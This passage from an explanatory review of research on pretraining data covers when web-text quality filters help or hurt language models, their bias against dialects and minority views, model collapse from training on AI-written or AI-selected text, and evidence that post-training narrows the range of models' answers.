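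The smallest model did better when trained on filtered text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. But with enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions. The largest model trained on the unfiltered pool had the best result. Scores on three question-answering tests showed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

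The DCLM version had only about 14 million tokens, 2.1% of the original 670 million, which may have been too small for a fair comparison. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested it with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

They also added junk to the pool. Random strings of letters hurt small models but did less damage to larger ones. With documents whose words were in random order, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than without them, even when the shuffled text was several times the size of the original pool. Only the most extreme mixture, with eight shuffled documents for every normal one, had not caught up by the end of training, and it was still improving. A shuffled sentence about France still contains the words "Paris" and "capital", so the model can learn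 that they belong together.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to handle junk separately from useful text, while a small one has to trade off between them. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model. If the training data comes from *k* tasks whose inputs never overlap, a model with capacity (matrix rank) of at least *k* can fit all of them without interference. Real web pages are harder to tell apart, so the proof illustrates the idea but doesn't establish it for language models.

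#### How much computing power it takes

These experiments used a tiny fraction of the web. To estimate what would happen with more text, Mohri and colleagues enlarged the pool and recorded how many passes through it a model needed before training on unfiltered text gave better results than training on the RefinedWeb version. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

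If the trend holds for a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens, the crossover would come near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ used in the largest current training runs cited. One of the two projections assumes four passes through the pool. At about six operations per parameter per token, that implies a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters.

The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest one in the experiments. It also concerns RefinedWeb, which relies mostly on rules. The study includes no similar projection for the DCLM quality classifier, so the point at which unfiltered text would outperform text selected by an AI judge on the full web remains unknown. The experiments also left out post-training and any weighting of the data, and they used a crawl from before 2023, when fewer web pages came from language models.

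Evidence from less extreme cases conflicts on how strict a filter should be. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* concludes that the best filtering strategy changes with model scale. Nait Saada and colleagues saw no clear trend once they allowed for noise, and they suspect the results differ because the other paper relied on extrapolation.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a German experiment in which several passes through a small, strictly filtered set consistently beat one pass through a larger, more loosely filtered one. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, unfiltered text often needed repeated passes to beat filtered text, whereas the looser German set was used only once. Both results can hold if strict filtering is better at ordinary training budgets and its advantage disappears at very large ones.

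### When a filter removes more truth than error

More text should hurt even a large model if enough of it is wrong in a way the model can't detect. A model trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough would presumably learn it. To see how common such text is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini compare each page with the textbook answer. The table shows their average counts.

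| Subject | Supports the answer | Refutes it | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Pages supporting the right answer outnumber pages refuting it by at least 12 to 1. But the count covers only a few subjects, which the researchers chose partly because their rare keywords are easy to search for. The questions also have settled answers, so the result may not hold for health rumours or contested politics. A page that correctly disputed a textbook would also count as refuting the right answer.

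Mohri and colleagues also derived a condition for when filtering helps. They assume that a well-trained model answers a question according to the share of similar documents that give each answer. Let *P* be the share that gives the right answer before filtering, and let *ρ* be the fraction of wrong documents that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right ones that it keeps. The share after filtering is then

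*P*′ = *P* / [*P* + *ρ*(1 − *P*)].

Filtering helps if *ρ* is below 1 and hurts if it is above 1. In medical genetics, *P* is 2.80 / 3.03, or about 92%, excluding pages that take no side. Even a perfect filter could therefore raise *P* by only about 8 percentage points, and a filter that keeps right and wrong pages at the same rate would leave it unchanged.

A filter is less likely to keep a correct minority claim. In the earlier example, the filter kept every document that repeated a mistaken consensus but only two of the 20 that were right, so *ρ* is 10. Such a filter makes the model's knowledge worse, though the model's scores on settled questions could still go up.

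Filtering thus makes sense for a developer with only enough compute to train on part of the web, particularly if the model is small and the discarded pages are garbage or repeat what other pages contain. It wastes usable information when the developer had enough compute to train on the discarded pages too, or when those pages are among the few that cover a subject. In the second case, more compute won't help unless the developer puts the pages back.

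*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives some support for this. It describes experiments that cut a chosen subject out of the training text. As computing power increased, the filtered models improved more slowly on that subject than unfiltered models did, so the gap between them widened. A quality filter usually removes less of a subject, so its effect should be weaker.

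### Dialects, cultures and views

The tests and loss figures above mostly concern standard English and conventional knowledge. A model could improve on all of them while becoming worse at understanding African American Language (AAL) or an unpopular political position.

The most direct evidence on dialect comes from filters for toxic text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compares a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4 with models of the same size trained on C4 after a toxicity classifier had removed pages. The strictest filter raised loss to about the level of an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic.

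Filtering also raised loss more on tweets in AAL than on tweets in the English associated with white Americans. The unfiltered model already predicted AAL less well, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, so filtering widened an existing gap. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtered models were worse at predicting the ones about women. Among the texts about ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, but filtering raised loss on that text the most.

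*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar pattern for AAL and for text that mentions minority identities, and attributes it to biased examples in the data used to train toxicity classifiers. The paper tests other ways of making a model less toxic, including further training on non-toxic text, so it supports the dialect finding but is not a second test of corpus filtering.

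Both studies are old, and a quality classifier measures different things than a toxicity classifier does. The audit by Deas and colleagues suggests that the FineWeb-Edu filter removes most documents that a detector labels as AAL, though the detector is unreliable. Training two models on the same crawl, one with the filter and one without, and comparing their losses on verified AAL would show whether the filter makes a model worse at predicting AAL.

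The nearest evidence on culture comes from models that match images with text. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) found in *No Filter* that keeping only English captions, a common practice, made such models worse at recognising cultural content and disadvantaged poorer communities. Training first on unfiltered data from around the world and then on English data improved cultural understanding without lowering scores on the popular benchmarks, which alone would not have revealed the problem.

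Loss can also fail to show that a filter has removed almost all text about a subject. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* proves that if a filter on a model's output accepts every document with a probability of at least *ε*, it can raise the loss per token on a document of *n* tokens by at most −ln(*ε*)/*n*. Suppose a filter blocks 99 out of every 100 documents about female actors. For documents of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most ln(100)/100, or about 0.05. The paper warns that filtering the training text raises similar concerns.

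The same could happen to opinions. A model might predict the rest of a dissenting essay well when given the first few sentences, yet almost never produce the dissenting view without such a prompt. To find out whether filtering has removed a minority view, researchers would therefore need to put open questions to models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, and measure how often the answers include the view and how accurately they explain it.

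## Does the loss grow when each generation of models selects or writes text for the next?

If a model almost never produces a dissenting view unprompted, text written with its help will seldom contain that view, and developers will train later models on some of that text. A small loss of such views in one generation could therefore grow in the next. In theory and in small experiments, the loss grows when models learn only from earlier models' output, but levels off when they also learn from a steady supply of human text. A simple calculation suggests that, at the web's present share of AI-written text, this feedback adds less to the loss than the first round of filtering does.

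The loss could grow through two loops. Models may train on text that earlier models wrote, in which case rare content disappears largely by chance, or on text that earlier models selected, in which case content disappears because those models scored it low. Real pipelines can contain both loops, since a filter may select from pages that include AI-written ones.

### Training on text that models wrote

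Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and eventually of quality, when developers train models on the output of earlier models. The best-known account comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Their simplest case assumes a model that learns the proportions in its training text perfectly and then writes a new corpus of *M* documents. If a claim appears in a share *q* of the original documents, the chance that no new document contains it is

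(1 − *q*)^*M* ≈ e^(−*qM*).

If a claim appears in one document out of a million, a new corpus of a million documents will miss it 37% of the time. The next model trains only on the new corpus, so it can't recover a missing claim. If the claim survives, it may have more or fewer copies than before, and the next generation starts from that number.

| Documents that make the claim at the start | Chance it is gone after one generation | After ten generations |
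|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 3% |

These figures hold for any large corpus whose size stays the same. They depend on the number of documents that make the claim, so a bigger corpus doesn't protect a claim that only one person has published.

Random sampling isn't biased against minority views, so a view with a 10% share has an expected share that stays at 10%. But a view that reaches zero can't come back, and rare views are closest to zero. Shumailov and colleagues show that repeated sampling must end with every document the same, and that a view's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. A view that starts at 10% therefore has a 90% chance of eventually vanishing.

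Two other errors add to the effect of sampling. A model may be unable to represent the true mix of text, just as a single bell curve can't represent data with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best fit. Either error can make a model write things that no human text contained.

To test this on language, the researchers took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model read each passage of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, and its output became the training text for the next generation. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real Wikipedia text. Later generations, trained without the original text, scored 20 to 28 points higher, which is worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the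 original text, performance fell only slightly.

Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and a small amount that the first model would never have produced. So the models lost variety and accumulated errors.

### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

The researchers in that experiment discarded all or most of the human text at each generation, which real developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the old text and adding to it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on the original kind of story rose with every generation. When the researchers kept all earlier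 stories and added the new ones, error stayed level or fell.

They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the errors add up in equal steps, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, each generation is a smaller part of the total, and the error that generation *i* adds shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*². The total is then at most

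1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error, however many generations follow. Having more data isn't enough by itself. If each model trains on a larger set that comes entirely from its predecessor, the steps shrink only as 1/*i*, and the error keeps growing slowly.

Rare content can disappear even when the average error stays bounded. In a third experiment, with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The story experiment was a weak test for this kind of loss because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories in a deliberately narrow style.

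#### Why 1% might matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in human data doesn't solve the problem, and that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also start from linear regression. With *n* training examples, *d* input features and noise *σ*², the error is roughly

*σ*²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where *p* is the synthetic share of the data and *c*² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove this floor unless their weight falls to almost nothing, and a developer can do that only by knowing which examples are synthetic.

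The floor is very low when *p* is small. If *σ*² and *c*² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% gives a floor of 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per feature. A share of 25% gives a floor of 0.0625, which the ordinary error reaches at just 16 examples per feature. "Collapse" at 1% therefore means that the error eventually stops falling, possibly at a very low level.

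Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a mixture of original and synthetic children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from more training. They expected the improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment didn't run far enough to show it.

The two results are compatible because they assume different errors. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, each generation adds new random errors, which partly cancel as data accumulates. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the synthetic examples all err in the same direction. A conventionality bias would also push examples in the same direction. If many models underrepresent the same dialect or the same dissenting view, collecting more of their text won't average the bias away.

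#### Where the dispute stands

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, from any rise in error to the disappearance of rare data. They conclude that future models are unlikely to fail catastrophically, because developers keep old data and improve its quality. But they expect models to lose some rare content, and consider it unclear how much or how fast. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the review isn't independent, which makes the concession about rare content more convincing.

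In the sampling process described above, a claim that appears in a single document would probably be gone within two generations. It takes far longer for every document to become the same, and the number of generations grows with the size of the corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

Later work has mostly refined the conditions under which collapse occurs. In the summary given by *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows, and even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training as a random walk and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse, so the training set must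 grow faster to prevent it.

The kind of synthetic text matters too. In larger pretraining experiments, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports benefits mainly from synthetic text that rephrased existing pages. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, in patterns like those of model collapse. Rephrasing a page can keep a rare claim that the model would never have written by itself, but it may lose the page's dialect or style.

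### Several models instead of one

Most of these experiments follow a single line of models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models that learn from one another's output would degrade less. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text at random into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal parts and trained a copy of the same small model on each part. Every model then wrote continuations of its passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled this output, divided it equally among the models and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round they measured the models' average perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

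A single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the text, but then deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models, each trained on a sixteenth of the text, started badly and improved over time. To find the best number, Hodel and West averaged perplexity over all rounds up to a given point. For OPT-125m, one model was best over the first three rounds and four models were best over all ten. For a version with 350 million parameters, the best number over ten rounds rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

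Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, while another model's text can still contain something new to it. Two of their checks support this. Adding a second model with the same training data didn't prevent the decline, and pairing OPT with GPT-2 worked better than pairing either model with a copy of itself. They also acknowledge that overfitting from repeated training on similar text appears to contribute a good deal to the decline. Dividing the data gives each model less text to overfit, so some of the benefit may come from smaller training sets rather than from differences between models.

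In the study's title, "epistemic diversity" means the number of models. The study didn't measure how many different claims the models could make, and dividing Wikipedia randomly among them doesn't give them different outlooks. A measure of how varied the models' predictions were rose with the number of models, but it fell over the ten rounds in every group, including the group of 16. Having several models slowed that decline in this small experiment.

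### Training on text that models chose

Selection has a direction, so it can remove a minority much faster than chance does. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of text of type *x* before selection and *w*(*x*) the rate at which the judge keeps it. Then

*p*_next(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*w*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*y*)*w*(*y*),

where the sum covers all types of text. The new share is proportional to *p*(*x*)*w*(*x*). If the next model reproduces this mix and the same judge selects from its output, the weights multiply. With a retention ratio *r*, a minority's odds after *t* rounds are *r*^*t* times its original odds.

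Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, with image generators in mind that offer a user several pictures, of which the user publishes one. If the user picks from many candidates according to a score *r*(*x*), the weight *w*(*x*) is proportional to e^*r*(*x*). The researchers proved that repeated training on the chosen output converges to the types that had the highest score in the first model's output. Types that tie for the highest score keep their original proportions relative to one another, and all others vanish.

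A small penalty only delays this outcome. With a retention ratio of 0.95, which an audit could easily miss, a minority's odds halve in about 14 rounds.

The researchers also tested the process on small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 pictures and a selection procedure kept 2,500. When the score was the probability that a picture showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes, as expected. In another test, the score was a classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. The classes' shares of the output still became more and more unequal, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than for others. A quality filter could likewise favor some dialects or subjects over others, even if its developer never meant to rank them.

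#### A worked example

Suppose a minority supplies 10% of the documents and the judge's retention ratio for it is 0.5. In a closed loop, the minority's odds start at 1 to 9 and halve each round. The table compares this loop with two others in which half of each round's text is fresh human text, still with 10% from the minority. The human text is filtered in one of these loops but not in the other.

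| Round | No fresh text | Half fresh text, all of it filtered | Half fresh text, only model text filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3.5% | 6.7% |

If *s* is the minority's share after filtering, the next pool contains a share *m* = 0.05 + 0.5*s*, which the filter turns into 0.5*m* / (1 − 0.5*m*). The share stops changing when this equals *s*, at about 3.5%, which is the level in the third column. Fresh text has the same stabilising effect in Ferbach and colleagues' theory, although there it bypasses selection, as in the last column. In their image experiment, a mixture with two-thirds real images kept the ten classes roughly equal.

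Their general theorem is more limited. If users choose among *K* candidates, it bounds the drift from the original mix only when selected synthetic data makes up less than 1/*K* of the training data. With four candidates, that means less than 25%. The theorem doesn't cover larger shares, though they don't necessarily cause collapse.

The example also assumes that each model reproduces its training mix exactly, that all the synthetic text comes from the latest model and that the ratio never changes. If post-training makes models write more conventionally than their training text, the minority would settle at a lower level. The loss is greatest when every judge has the same bias. If developers use judges with different preferences, the losses could partly cancel, since a ratio of 0.5 in one round and 2 in the next leaves the odds where they started.

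Fresh human text may also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model people whose tastes shift towards the model output they see. When the system trains only on selected synthetic data, one option comes to dominate, and an early advantage can decide which. With enough outside reference data, the system reaches the same stable mix wherever it starts. But the reference data has to be independent of the loop, and new human writing may not be if its authors read mostly AI-written text.

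### How close real pipelines are to these loops

Estimates of the AI-written share of the web vary. After correcting for detector errors and the make-up of its sample, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. It also finds that the rise is speeding up. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports signs of AI writing or substantial editing on one in ten of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. The share was above a third among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, according to *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026).

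The next table uses the worked example to show what such shares would mean, again with a 10% minority, a retention ratio of 0.5 and a filter that covers the whole pool.

| AI-written share of the pool | Minority's eventual share after filtering |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 3.5% |
| 75% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

When AI-written text makes up 25% of the pool, the first round of filtering cuts the minority's share from 10% to 5.3%, and repeating the process indefinitely lowers it only to 4.5%. Feedback becomes a larger problem than the first round of filtering only if AI-written text comes to dominate the pool.

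The share of AI-written pages can differ between the pool and the training mix, though. The DCLM filter, which learned partly from model output, may well favour such pages. If a filter kept them at twice the rate of human pages, a quarter of the pool would become 40% of the selected text, and the minority would settle at 3.9% instead of 4.5%. Also, many of the pages in these estimates are human pages that AI has edited. Editing probably removes dialect more often than it removes an unpopular claim, so the feedback loop may reduce variety in form sooner than variety in opinion.

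Developers can also return to old crawls, an option the replacement experiments exclude. Filtering the same archive again with the same judge removes nothing further, so the loss from selection grows only if models write new text or if one judge's decisions train the next judge, as in *MiniCPM4*. An archive preserves only what people had written by the time of the crawl. Reports of newly discovered side effects and dissent on new questions have to come from recent pages, where the AI-written share is highest.

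The evidence is also limited because the laboratory models are thousands of times smaller than current ones, and most of the experiments leave out post-training, human editors and quality filters. The experiments show that the loops can cause losses, but the rates of loss may differ in commercial models.

### Can selection prevent collapse?

A filter that removes bad synthetic text should slow the accumulation of errors, and would probably catch the text about jackrabbits. It would do less to prevent the loss of variety. Shumailov and colleagues' later models mostly wrote text to which the first model assigned high probability, and a perplexity filter keeps that kind of text while discarding some of the unusual human pages that could restore variety. Selection also can't bring back anything that has disappeared, because if *p*(*x*) is zero, *p*_next(*x*) is zero whatever the weight.

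Removing only the synthetic pages would avoid this, but a developer has to find them first. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated. Hodel and West conclude from earlier work that filtering, fresh data and more varied data all reduce the decline but, in most experiments, don't prevent it entirely.

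Selection works best when the judge can check the content directly, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. An unconventional answer then passes if it is correct. Most claims on web pages can't be checked this way, so the outcome depends on whether the judge gives more credit for being correct (*T*) or for agreeing with the consensus (*C*). Where the consensus is wrong, each round of selection with Ferbach and colleagues' weights multiplies the correct view's odds by e^(*T* − *C*).

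With the earlier example's values, *T* = 0.4 and *C* = 1.0, the factor is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. After five rounds in a closed loop, the correct view's odds fall to about 5% of their original value. If the judge instead gave 1.0 for being correct and 0.4 for agreement, the factor would be about 1.8, and the correct view would become more common with each round.

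## Are models' answers becoming narrower, and is filtering the cause?

Studies disagree about whether models' answers are becoming narrower. By one measure, newer models make a wider range of claims than older ones, though still a narrower range than a web search returns. By other measures, each model repeats itself more than its predecessors did. Much of the narrowness appears after pretraining, when developers turn a model into an assistant. No published experiment seems to have measured how much filtering adds to it.

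### Counting claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured epistemic diversity directly, as the range of claims a model makes about a topic. The study tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop and the Falklands War. Each model received 200 differently worded requests about each topic. A language model then split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other.

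If a share *p*ᵢ of a model's claims about a topic falls in group *i*, the diversity index is

*D* = exp( −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ ).

*D* is calculated from entropy in the same way as the equivalent number of equally common subjects in a filtered corpus. Suppose two models each make 100 claims about a drug, covering the same four points. One model makes each point 25 times, so *D* is 4. The other makes 85 claims that the drug relieves pain and five claims for each of the remaining points, so *D* is only 1.8. Someone who asks the second model a few questions will mostly read about pain relief, even though the model can produce all four points.

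Larger samples of claims tend to include more rare ones, so Wright and colleagues estimated how much of the full range of claims behind each sample it had captured, and cut the larger samples down to a common level of coverage. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on up to 40 Google results per topic. The table shows the averages from their statistical model.

| Source of the claims | Diversity index |
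|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| Models supplied with passages from web pages | 1,596 |
| Web search | 3,111 |

GPT-5 was the most diverse model, with an index of 2,621. Web search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, so GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse than search. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, gives the second figure as 18.7% too. The true gap may be larger, because the search results captured less of their full range than the models' answers did.

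The method could also exaggerate the gap. The grouping program missed some matches, and many web authors probably word the same fact in more ways than one model does. Some of the web's extra "claims" may therefore be repeats in different words.

Diversity rose from older to newer versions in most model families, with the largest jumps for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Qwen was the exception. Small models were more diverse than large ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to large models memorising more. Small models may instead score higher because they make more mistakes, since the index counts false claims the same way as true ones.

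The researchers also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones for five countries, and the local ones significantly more for none. Supplying web passages helped more on topics from countries where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers ran these searches from the United States. The results apply to people who ask in English, and someone who asked in Japanese might get different claims.

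### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They took 100 requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model. The main analysis covered 25 models. They used an embedding model to score the answers' similarity, with 1 as the maximum.

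When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead found a median similarity of about 0.7 between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, with 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeding 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence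 therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but much of the original gap came from the answers sharing a topic and a format.

Neither study has a human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so a model that reproduced human writing would also use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a small scale, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from AI.

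#### Shared meaning, different form

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, replaced the single similarity score with 25 measures. They collected answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended requests. For each measure they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model (*D*_same), from different models (*D*_different) and between random answers to any request (*D*_random). They combined these as

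*N* = (*D*_random − *D*_different) / (*D*_random − *D*_same).

*N* is 1 when different models' answers are as close together as one model's own answers, and 0 when they are as far apart as random answers. For embeddings, the distance was 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between different models' answers and 0.101 between one model's own answers, so *N* = 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.91.

| What the measure compares | *N* |
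|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Emotional tone | 0.797 |
| Use of lists | 0.700 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Sequences of words | 0.341 |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.101 |

So the models' answers were mostly similar in content and differed in presentation. Content matters more for epistemic diversity, because different opening phrases add no new claims.

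Embeddings measure content imprecisely, though. When people rated how similar two answers were in meaning, their ratings correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and at 0.61 with the sentence-by-sentence measure. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 models from five families, released from 2024 to 2026, and found that different models' answers moved 10% closer together by embeddings but 9.6% further apart by the sentence-by-sentence measure. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

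Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, also found convergence using embeddings, across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When they asked for original uses of everyday objects, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For more general requests, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. Since the finer measure gives the opposite result, there is stronger evidence that models are converging on the same broad themes than on the same specific content.

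These results do not contradict the rise that Wright and colleagues found. They pooled one model's answers to 200 different requests about a topic, whereas the other studies compared answers to the same request. A newer model's answers to many questions about the Falklands War might together contain more facts, even if its answers to any one question are nearly the same each time.

People's writing may be converging as well. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) links the use of language models to a loss of variety in how people write. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment in which writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that were rated better but were more alike. If this is common, the web text developers collect in future will be narrower even before it is filtered, which would add to the risk of model collapse.

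### Four possible causes

Models' answers may be narrow because the web contains mostly one kind of answer, or because filtering removes pages that offer others. Post-training may also teach the model to favour one kind of answer over equally good alternatives. Decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next word, may suppress less probable choices. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they list pretraining data and post-training among the candidates.

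Temperature, the best-known decoding setting, raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results, so a low temperature *T* favours the most probable words. But a higher temperature often can't restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have picked each of several options equally often, more than 94% of their responses were the same option. For some requests, the favoured option's log-probability was more than 14 higher than an alternative's, which means odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would halve a gap of 14 to 7, which still means odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the problem to post-training.

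Chat templates may also make models' answers narrower. These templates wrap each request in markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that they make answers more alike, even at high sampling temperatures.

### A human preference for familiar text

During post-training, developers often have people rate or compare answers and then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. They write the rating of an answer *y*, apart from noise, as

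*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + *α* ln *p*(*y*),

where *r*_true is the answer's real merit and *p*(*y*) is its probability under the base model, which has had no post-training. If *α* is above zero, raters give extra credit for typical text.

To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and *α* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. But equally correct answers may differ in clarity, so raters could have had good reason to prefer some of the typical ones.

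A common form of preference training maximises the average rating minus a penalty, *β* times a measure of how far the model has moved from the base model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to *p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*). Substituting the biased rating gives

*p*\*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^*γ* × e^(*r*_true(*y*)/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

If several answers have the same merit, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only *p*(*y*)^*γ* affects their relative shares. For example, if *γ* is 3 and three equally good answers have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, their probabilities after training are about 78%, 17% and 5%. The least common answer loses three-quarters of its share.

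This is a conventionality bias as defined for AI judges, except that it starts with human raters. Its size is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for a whole answer. Their estimates therefore show the direction of the effect but not how large *γ* is in practice.

AI raters could add their own bias. Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then use its scores in place of new human ratings. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of reward models and AI judges. The scores matched people's average ratings less well among answers of similar quality and among answers that people disagreed about. Correlations usually fall when only similar items are compared, so part of that drop is little evidence of a flaw in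 the AI raters. But if a reward model gives different scores to answers that people rate equally, training will favour one of them for no good reason.

### The same model before and after post-training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied several versions of Olmo 3 built from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. All the versions had therefore learned from the same filtered corpus. The researchers collected 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks, using the same decoding settings, and measured the answers' diversity with embeddings.

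The Think and Instruct versions went through three stages of post-training. They learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better answer in a pair, and finally went through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check. The RL-Zero versions had only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

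| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
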